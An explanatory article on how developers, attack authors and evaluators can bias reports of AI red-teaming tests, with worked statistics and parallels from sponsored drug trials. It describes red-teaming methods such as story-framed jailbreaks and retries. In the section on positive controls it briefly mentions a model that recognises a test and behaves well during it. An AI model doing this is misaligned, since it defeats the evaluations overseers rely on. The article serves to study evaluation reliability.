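# Reporting bias when the beneficiary writes up adversarial tests of AI

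## Who writes up adversarial tests of AI, and what do they stand to gain?

Adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make a system or a claim fail, is one of the main ways of checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The person or organisation that writes up such a test is often a beneficiary, meaning one that gains if the test comes out a particular way. For example, a company may test a chatbot it is about to sell, or a researcher may measure an attack she has just invented. Reporting bias is a systematic difference between what testers found and what they report, and it arises when someone chooses what to publish or how to describe it. An interest in the result is a reason to check a report, but it does not show that the report is false.

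The most familiar kind of adversarial test is red teaming, in which people or programs look for harmful or unwanted behaviour in an AI system. A tester might ask a chatbot how to build a weapon and, if it refuses, try again with the request presented as part of a story. Teams once did this mainly to collect examples of what could go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift towards numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that a scorer counts as having made the system fail. This shift matters for bias because the rate depends on what the tester tried and counted, whereas a single working attack proves that a failure is possible, whoever found it and however long it took.

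The scorer may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that reads and scores each output. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, 35 used LLM judges, and 23 did not define harm.

In AI debate, two debaters, usually AI models, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Its proponents hope that people could use it to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer that may be wrong. The main measure is how often judges pick the right answer under each procedure.

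Chatbots have also made informal adversarial tests possible. Someone with a theory pastes it into one or more chatbots, asks them to refute it, and publicly reports that they could not.

Developers publish much of their red teaming in system cards, which report their tests of a model at release (some companies call them model cards or model reports). According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main evidence for oversight decisions. Regulators are therefore starting to rely on documents written by the companies that sell the models.

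### What each beneficiary would like to find

| Who writes the report | Result the writer prefers | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the system | Few successful attacks | A release on time, and customers and regulators who do not worry |
| Author of a defence | Few successful attacks with the defence, many without it | Publication, adoption, sometimes sales |
| Author of an attack | Many successful attacks, and more than rival methods achieve | Publication, reputation, sometimes clients for testing services |
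| Proponent of AI debate | Judges who are more accurate with debate than with consultancy | Support for the method and for further work on it |
| Owner of an idea | Chatbots that fail to refute it | Credibility for the idea |
| Outside evaluator | Mild findings that protect access, or alarming ones that attract notice | Future work with the developer, or funding and influence |

These are tendencies, and one organisation can contain several of them. A company's red team may build its reputation by finding failures, even if the sales department would prefer fewer. The developer's interest also changes as release approaches. Months before, it wants to find as many failures as it can because it can still fix them, but in the week of release it wants the model to pass the same tests. When a system card compares a new model with its predecessor, the developer benefits if the old model scores poorly.

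The interests of outside evaluators are the hardest to identify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates first-party testing by developers and second-party testing by their contractors from third-party testing, which it values for its lack of commercial and contractual ties. But third parties still need access to the model. Developers decide who gets it and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

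An evaluator can have an interest in the results without being paid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies do give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use. That is a much smaller interest than a fee or a shareholding. A motive to find alarming results is harder to document. An evaluator who relies on donations, or who already believes that AI is very dangerous, could have one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes political and ideological conflicts of interest as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage.

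### Bias, fraud and honest error

In an invented example, a firm that sells a chatbot to banks sends it 300 attack prompts, and 12 succeed, an attack success rate of 4%. If the firm knows this and publishes 1%, that is fraud. If a faulty script drops three successes from the count, that is an honest error, and the next faulty script might as easily add three. Reporting bias can occur without fraud or error. Even if every published figure is true and comes from a real test, the report can mislead because the choices behind it favor the same result.

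Writers may not notice their own bias. Honest errors also create bias when people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. An engineer would probably look for a bug in the script after seeing a failure rate of 12%, but accept a rate of 2% without checking.

### Five points of entry

Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security vendor, argues that an attack success rate depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and by what means) and the sampling, as well as on the model itself. Changing any of the first four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. Readers of such reports can look for bias in five places: the choice of test, the effort spent on it, the scoring, the selection of runs, and the wording.

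The bank-chatbot firm tests with 300 prompts from a public collection of known attacks, which its engineers know and have partly patched against. If they had instead written 300 new prompts about things a bank's chatbot can do, such as moving money or disclosing a balance, perhaps 45 would have worked. Those successes go unreported because nobody ran that test, not because anyone suppressed the results.

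The choice of prompts can also push a rate up. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. They judged that only one of the ten prompts in the set's political category clearly asked for something forbidden by the policy of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A chatbot that answers such prompts looks unsafe, which helps anyone promoting an attack.

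Choosing a test also means choosing its size. On Kaur's figures, a test needs at least 299 prompts before a system that fails once in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. A system that fails once in ten thousand would get through 300 prompts without a failure about 97% of the time, and its developer could truthfully report zero failures.

The success rate also depends on how much effort the testers make. The firm sends each of its 300 prompts once, and 12 get through. A patient attacker would reword and retry, and with, say, five tries per prompt, 39 would have got through. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests, with no attack technique added, 50 times each to an older open model that had ranked among the safest in an earlier study. They set the model to give highly varied answers and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 answers passed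 the judge. The success rate was 83%. Developers, by contrast, are tempted to put too little effort into attacking their own systems. Charnock and colleagues note that examining a company's internal records may reveal that its tests relied on weak attacks or missed parts of the system, and so overstated how robust it was.

Someone then has to score the 300 answers. The firm's LLM judge counts an attack as successful only if the chatbot gives complete, usable instructions, which yields the 12. Counting partial help as well would have yielded 24. Wan and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the scorer. On the same 520 responses from one model, one automated scorer gave a success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while a human reader put it at 5.0%. The two scorers also gave different answers on which of two models was more vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference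 between the models. On a five-point harm scale, the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only the maximum did.

Part of that spread was error, since the scorer with the higher figure had flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. The human reference was a single annotator, and the models were small and old. Wan and colleagues did not set out to show that anyone picks a scorer for the number it gives. But their result means that a beneficiary could do so without departing from common practice, and that a reader who sees only the rate could not tell.

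Selection of runs is the opening that people usually have in mind when they talk of cherry-picking. Suppose the firm runs its 300 prompts four times on the same version of the chatbot and gets 12, 15, 9 and 18 successes. The differences are chance. The average is 13.5, or 4.5%, and the firm reports the 9. (If the 9 had come from a corrected version, the one that customers will use, reporting it would be fair, provided that the firm checked it with a fresh run.)

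A single headline figure can also conceal selection. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which the inventors of an attack reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a leading rival. The inventors had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for their own method, but had sampled only one for the rival. Whole studies can be selected too. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who commission outside reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect a favourable result.

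The remaining source of bias is wording. Nine successful attacks in 300 become "resists 97% of attacks", which may then become "robust against adversarial attack" in a sales brochure. A full description would be that in the best of four runs, 9 of 300 publicly known prompts, each sent once, got complete instructions from the chatbot, according to an automated judge. The 97% figure is also true, but a bank would need the full description to work out what it is buying.

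The choice of test and the effort spent on it affect what can be found, so strictly speaking they come before any gap between the findings and the report. They belong on the list because the harm comes from reporting the number without the conditions that produced it. A vendor of security tests could also make the same five choices about the same chatbot to opposite effect, using fresh prompts, many retries and a judge quick to count attacks as successful, then reporting its most dramatic run. Its headline about a broken banking assistant would be just as true.

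### The case for self-testing

Developers have good reasons to test their own systems, and often nobody else could. They know what went into the training and which safety problems came up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. They also note that building a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes independent replication too expensive for most researchers. Some risks exist only inside the company. The damage an AI agent could do there depends on its permissions and on how closely staff watch it. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer could build a copy of that internal environment for outsiders, but that outsiders would struggle to verify it, and the real environment changes constantly.

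Anthropic, an AI developer, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all the information behind its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Expertise is another reason for developers to evaluate their own systems. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues against self-evaluation, comparing it to a company auditing its own accounts. But it concedes that the self-evaluations of several major AI companies are often methodologically sophisticated and commendably transparent, and that regulators rarely have the knowledge to design such tests themselves. The paper offers its own independent method to fill that gap, so its authors also stand to gain.

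Liability gives an AI developer a reason to find its product's failures before release, since it may have to answer in court for injuries, but not necessarily a reason to publish them. Even the incentive to find them is limited. Bengio and colleagues confirm that tort, contract and criminal law all apply to AI companies, but report that it remains unclear how well these frameworks fit, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread across the companies that build, adapt and deploy a model. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that does not.

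The claim that nobody else can run the test is also somewhat circular, because the developer decides who else may try. That has begun to change. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and the following month OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). For most tests of most systems, though, there is still no report unless the developer writes one.

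Much the same is true outside the companies. The inventor of an attack knows its settings better than a rival who runs it once for a comparison table, and the person who proposed an idea may be the only one willing to spend an evening looking for flaws in it.

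## How much can selection alone change a result?

A reader who can estimate the probabilities involved can calculate the size of the distortion. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company claims that a new filter makes its chatbot safe. If the filter has a 90% chance of passing a test when the claim is true and a 30% chance when it is false, one pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. The reader multiplies her earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio. If she thought the claim as likely to be true as false, her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

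A ratio of 1 would not change her belief, and a ratio below 1 would lower it. A failure on this test has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and would lower her belief from 50% to 12.5%.

### Hidden repeats

Suppose the company can run the test up to five times, with fresh prompts each time, and publish a single pass. The reader sees the same sentence as before, but it now shows only that there was at least one pass in five tries. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1⁵, or nearly 1, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, if it is false. The ratio is about 1.2, so the reader's belief should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

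| Tries the company allows itself | Chance of a pass to report, claim true | Chance of a pass to report, claim false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

When a company repeats a test and publishes only a pass, the second try weakens that pass as evidence more than any later try does. By the tenth try, a published pass is almost no evidence that the filter works, because a company with a useless filter would nearly always have a pass to publish.

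If the company got four failures and then a pass, the full record has a likelihood ratio of 3 × (1/7)⁴, or about 1 in 800. The company, or anyone else who saw all five results, would conclude that the filter almost certainly does not work, while a reader who sees only the pass and assumes it was the only test would think there is a 75% chance that it works.

The calculation assumes that the five tries are independent. If the company sends identical prompts to a model that always gives identical answers, it gains nothing by repeating the test. Real repeats, with a new random seed, reworded prompts or a different judge, probably fall between these two cases.

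It also assumes that the reader knows about the five tries, which she usually does not. Suppose she thinks that half of all companies test once and half allow themselves five attempts. A reported pass then has a ratio of about 1.7 and raises her belief to 63%. Because other companies retry, a company that tested only once loses 12 percentage points of her belief, which gives it a reason to commit publicly to its tests beforehand (pre-registration).

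### The best of ten

Selective reporting can distort a measured rate as well as a pass-or-fail result. Suppose a company builds ten variants of a chatbot, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each with 100 attacks. By chance, most of the measured rates will fall between 7% and 13%, and the lowest of the ten will be about 5.7% on average. If the company publishes only the lowest, it will appear to have cut the success rate nearly in half, even though all ten variants are equally vulnerable.

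If the inventor of an attack tries ten equally good versions and reports only the best, the reported success rate will average almost 15%, about 1.5 times the true rate.

This is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes it in auctions for oil rights, where each bidder must estimate how much oil a tract holds. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated, so winning is bad news about the tract's value. Similarly, coming first among ten variants suggests that a variant had some luck.

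Larger samples reduce the effect of luck. With 1,000 attacks on each variant, the lowest rate would average about 8.6%. The company could also retest the winning variant alone with a fresh set of attacks, which would bring the average back to 10%.

If the variants really differ, choosing the one with the lowest rate is good engineering, and that variant is probably safer than most of the others. But its published rate will be too low on average unless the company retests it. The same problem arises when a developer privately tests several model variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score.

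### Stopping at a favourable moment

A tester with only one variant can still choose when to stop. Suppose the true rate is again 10%, and the tester checks the running rate after every 20 attacks, up to 100, stopping as soon as it is 5% or lower. The chance of stopping at 5% or lower at one of the five checks is about 45%. If the tester had committed to all 100 attacks, the chance of ending at 5% or lower would be about 6%.

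Most of that comes from the first check, where one success in 20 attacks is good enough to stop. That result favours a true rate of 5% over one of 10% by only about 1.4 to 1, whether the tester had planned on 20 attacks or stopped there because the number looked good. Readers can see how weak this evidence is if they have the raw count, but not if they are told only that the success rate was 5%.

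Counts do not help if the tester keeps testing and hides the later results. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou 2023, preliminary draft) models someone who must show all results up to some point but can hide everything after it. In the paper's example, an assistant professor wants a pay rise, and the dean thinks there is a 20% chance that his research is good. She will give a small rise if her belief reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. The professor picks a test that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight, so a pass would raise her belief to exactly 40%.

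But after a pass he can secretly take a second, conclusive test. If he passes again, he shows both results and gets the big rise. If he fails, he shows only the first result and still gets the small rise. A dean who expects this will discount a lone pass.

In Lou's model, the professor's best answer is a harder first test that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass now takes the dean straight to 80%, so the professor has nothing to gain from further secret testing and the dean has no reason to suspect it. Lou also describes an earlier model by Henry (2009), in which suspicion of selective disclosure may push a researcher to do more research than he would in public. Suspicious readers can therefore improve the tests people choose to run, but they have to understand the other side's options as well as this dean does, which is a lot to expect of someone reading a product announcement.

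### What "no failures found" supports

Readers can also conclude too much from a test that the developer ran once and reported in full. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests. A model that fails at a rate *p* passes this test with probability (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds 0.57%. The clean result therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one harmful answer in 174.

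A test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful answers does not rule out a low rate of them. A model that answers harmfully 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing, yet it would give about a thousand harmful answers to a million prompts of the same kind. If the developer can try three fresh sets of 520 prompts and publish only one that the model passes, the chance of having a clean run to publish rises to 93%.

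A clean result is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur compares a model that fails on 1% of prompts with one that fails half as often. No failures in 520 prompts favours the better model by about 14 to 1. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours it by only 1.3 to 1.

One failure in 520 favours the worse model by about 1.5 to 1 when the harm is the rarer one. But it favours the better model when the harm is the more common one, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times.

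A regulator might think it 100 times as bad to release an unsafe model as to delay a safe one. Starting from even odds, she would want evidence that favors safety by 100 to 1. By Kaur's figures, that takes 915 clean prompts if the worse model fails 1% of the time, 9,204 if it fails 0.1% of the time, and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. The largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100 prompts.

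All these numbers treat each prompt as an independent draw, which overstates how much information the prompts provide. People usually write test prompts in families, from a template or by paraphrase, and a model that resists one prompt in a family will probably resist the others. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within it have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction gives 520 prompts an effective sample size of about 153.

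The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second public test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and genuine attacks may look more like the test prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attacks that would settle the question.

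### Skilled attackers and positive controls

In serious red teaming, an expert often works without a fixed list of prompts, adapting each message to the model's previous answers. If a hundred such messages fail, Kaur counts them as one trial, because each message depended on the ones before it. All hundred could have failed because the expert's first guess about where the model is weak was wrong. A second trial means starting again with another operator or seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

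A developer that counts 100 independent trials without a failure can claim an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, whereas the bound from a single trial is 95%, too high to be informative. Kaur considers miscounting independent trials the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in its own favour.

One campaign can still provide strong evidence if the attacker is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose she would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Her failure is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if she would also break acceptable models 85% of the time, her failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model. These rates are Kaur's illustrations,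 and nobody has measured them for a real red team. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so readers can learn little from that rate alone about how strong the evidence from a failed attack is.

Readers need to know how often testers find a dangerous behaviour when it is present. Testers can measure this with a positive control, by using the same methods on a model known to have the behaviour. If they detect it only one time in twenty, their failure to find it in a new model is almost no evidence that it is absent. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate against them.

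Positive controls also have weaknesses. The developer picks the control, and an easy one makes the testers look better than they are. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it would also be harder to catch than the control was. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, as Kaur concedes.

### What developers would have to publish

Kaur proposes a reporting template with one entry for each kind of harm. Each entry reports the unit of trial (a prompt or a whole campaign), the exact numbers of trials and failures, how many answers the testers sampled per prompt, the correlation within families, the success rate on the positive control, and the strongest claim these data support. Kaur maintains that laboratories already have the necessary data when they run an evaluation.

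In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that included exact counts of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the disclosures gave the correlation. The newest is from May 2025, so the review covers none of today's leading models.

Even exact counts can leave the important rate unclear. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports failures on four of 328 held-out prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of answers that failed. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which matters more because users receive individual answers.

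The template has no field for runs that the developer made but didn't report, so a company could fail four times and still fill in every field truthfully for its fifth attempt. Kaur recommends pre-registration as a separate reform.

The paper is a preprint, and Kaur's employer, APIsec, could benefit if its customers stopped relying on free public test sets, but much of the paper defends those test sets as adequate for common harms. Readers don't have to trust Kaur on the bounds, because they can check them on a calculator. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The verdicts on which test sets are large enough are less reliable, because they depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed from sparse published estimates.

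### When readers treat silence as bad news

Readers can respond to selective reporting by assuming the worst about anything missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that buyers who do this can force a seller to disclose everything. In his example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples and is allowed to be vague about the number but not to lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number, even if he will never see these customers again.

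The same reasoning would apply to developers if they had all run one standard test. The developer with the lowest attack success rate publishes it to stand out. The second-best is then the best of those that haven't published, so it publishes too, to avoid being grouped with the rest. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

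Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he will be vague only if that leaves buyers with an estimate at least as high as the full truth would. If vagueness ever produced a higher estimate, buyers would overestimate the product on average. Buyers who understand his strategy do not overestimate on average, so he gains nothing by being vague.

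Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those she has seen. Selection does limited harm because she knows how many facts there were. Likewise, a reader who knows that 5.7% was the lowest of ten results can estimate a true rate near 10%.

All this assumes, as Milgrom openly states, that the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggests studying the case where the buyer cannot check how much data the salesman has, but does not pursue it.

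Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, summarises models by Dye (1985) and by Jung and Kwon (1988) in which a sender may or may not have evidence. Senders with good evidence disclose it, while those with bad evidence stay silent and can't be distinguished from senders who have none.

The company with the filter can do the same. If a reader knows that it ran the test once and would have published a pass, she can infer a failure from silence, and her belief falls from 50% to 12.5%. If she thinks there is only an even chance that it ran the test, her belief falls to 39%. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, her belief falls only to 48%, so the company can hide a failure with little effect on her belief.

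*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that, across a number of models, unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. In the paper's own case, investors do not know how long a trader was active before the trading record begins, so the trader can drop an unprofitable early period and claim a shorter history. A red team that reclassifies its first bad rounds as pilot runs does much the same thing.

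When they have large amounts of data, Gao's senders drop individual observations until the rest looks like the complete data of someone with a better product. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks and 100 succeed. If it excludes 82 of the successes because the prompts were ambiguous, it can publish 18 successes in 918 attacks, a rate just under 2%. An honest developer with a much safer model would publish the same result after running 918 attacks. Only a reader who knew about the original 1,000 attacks could tell the two reports apart.

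Selective reporting harms honest developers. In Gao's model, senders with favourable facts or little data disclose everything and still face scepticism, while those with plenty of unfavourable data benefit by imitating them. The more uncertain readers are about how much data a sender started with, the easier this imitation is. Gao observes that verifying that data are real is easier than verifying that they are complete. AI testing seems a clear example, since a developer can run another thousand prompts without anyone outside knowing.

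Real readers may be less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts, even when they know the other side has information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, guessed accurately how receivers would act. Readers of a developer's safety report seldom get such feedback, because the missing tests rarely come to light.

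If readers knew how many tests were run, the situation would be closer to the one that Grossman and Milgrom describe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether the developer ran an evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and how it deals with the risk that unwelcome results go unreported. Grossman's argument assumes that sellers may stay silent but may not lie. A developer asked directly about unreported runs could still lie, but its only other way to hide them would be to visibly refuse to answer.

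## What has been learned about interested authors in medicine and other fields?

Medicine has the most evidence on how a stake in the result affects research, because companies pay for many trials of their own products and other people often test the same products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60% of the other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of the sponsored ones did.

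The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on standard quality checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how well they kept track of patients, or whether they seemed to report outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were more likely to have adequate blinding, which hides who is getting which treatment.

But a sponsor can influence things that the checklist does not cover. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers list several, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. A company can randomise its patients properly and still compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave another trial unpublished. The pooled data do show a problem with wording. Conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others,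 though that figure comes from just six papers.

### Trials that never reached the journals

Researchers need a complete list of trials to find out what is missing from the journals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for new drugs, because a company seeking approval must report all its mid- and late-stage trials and submit the protocols before the trials start. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions.

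*Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, gives their counts. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. The FDA considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 published conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average.

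*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that replacing published data with FDA data lowered the measured effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) by 10% and that of nefazodone by 41%. Every fluoxetine trial had been published in a journal, so the 10% drop must have come from what the articles reported rather than from unpublished trials.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer drugs to the same 74 and traces what happened to all 105.

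| Stage | Positive trials | Negative trials | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA's verdict | 53 | 52 | 0 |
| After some trials went unpublished | 52 | 25 | 28 |
| After articles omitted or switched outcomes | 62 | 15 | 28 |
| After favourable wording in abstracts | 67 | 10 | 28 |

Articles presented ten failed trials as successes by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. Nobody could have detected this without the FDA's files. That may be why Lundh and colleagues found no difference in selective outcome reporting, since the papers they reviewed mostly had to rely on what the studies' authors had published.

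The record has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA. For the older drugs, only four of the 37 negative trials (11%) were. The follow-up counts one more of the older trials as negative than the 2008 figures did.

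Of the eight negative trials that were not reported openly, six were unpublished, five of them trials of the drug vilazodone. The other two were failed trials of desvenlafaxine, which their authors pooled in one article, using a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The abstract gave the pooled result, which was statistically significant, but the results of the individual trials did not appear until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the FDA's figures, the result was not statistically significant.

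Overall, journals overstated the effect of the newer drugs half as much as that of the older ones (0.05 on a standard scale, down from 0.10). The overstatement disappears if the comparison covers only doses that the FDA unambiguously approved. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to laws and journal rules on trial registration, but think that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough. The sample includes only four drugs, all of one class.

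### Choosing the opponent

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed company-funded trials that compared different companies' newer antipsychotics directly with one another, to see whether the winner depended on the sponsor. The results in the title are suspicious because no consistent ranking of the three drugs could produce them. Heres and colleagues looked for possible causes in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics, the wording, and the publication of one trial several times. For example, a rival drug looks weak if patients get too little of it, and it causes more side effects if the dose rises too fast.

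An earlier edition of the Cochrane review found that conclusions favoured the drug under test 5.9 times as often when its own maker paid for the study as when the maker of the comparison drug did, according to AAFP's summary for family doctors, *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. The interval is wide, from 2.8 to 12.5.

None of this proves that sponsorship causes the difference, because companies may put money into drugs that work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

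Across 509 published trials, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved. The figure was 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with one another, where rival companies want opposite results.

Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data and found that most of the effect came from non-publication. Trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, dosage and patients regardless of who paid for them, which seems to count against the explanations that Heres and colleagues considered. But antipsychotics were too small a part of Oostrom's sample to show an effect either way. The method also holds the pair of drugs constant, so it leaves out any advantage from choosing a weak comparison drug. Oostrom found separately that companies do choose worse comparison drugs, and that the drugs they test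 are better to begin with.

### Smaller effects after adjustment

Psychiatry may have unusually severe reporting bias. Turner and colleagues note that similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found less reporting bias than for antidepressants. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) looked at medicine more widely, combining studies with 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses (a meta-analysis pools trials of the same question). Commercially funded trials showed effects about 5% larger, but the uncertainty interval included no difference.

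That average combined two sets of studies. Those that looked only at who paid found no exaggeration, while those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial found an average exaggeration of 12% (interval 3% to 21%). If this holds up, control over the trial matters more than the money, but the researchers ask for confirmation.

*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project with data on 4,936 trials. Its preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of those trials, is an exaggeration of 10%. Lundh co-authored both papers, so the smaller estimates do not come from a rival group of researchers.

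They are also compatible with the Cochrane figures. A company that tests a promising drug in a large trial will often get a favourable result without exaggerating anything. A comparison of the trials that reviewers could find also probably misses much of the bias from unpublished trials.

Raw success rates are even harder to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). But successful trials probably attract more citations, so a sample of the most cited trials would contain many successes even if sponsors had no influence.

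### Conviction without money

Many psychotherapy researchers have a favourite therapy, a preference known as allegiance. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, looked for it in 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. Two of them read each trial's introduction, methods and references, without seeing the results, for signs such as an author who had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. They then compared trials with and without allegiance within each meta-analysis.

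The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials with allegiance as in trials without it (interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 times as large when an author had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, but only six meta-analyses included such trials and the interval was wide (1.15 to 4.99). As with the drug trials, overall study quality did not differ.

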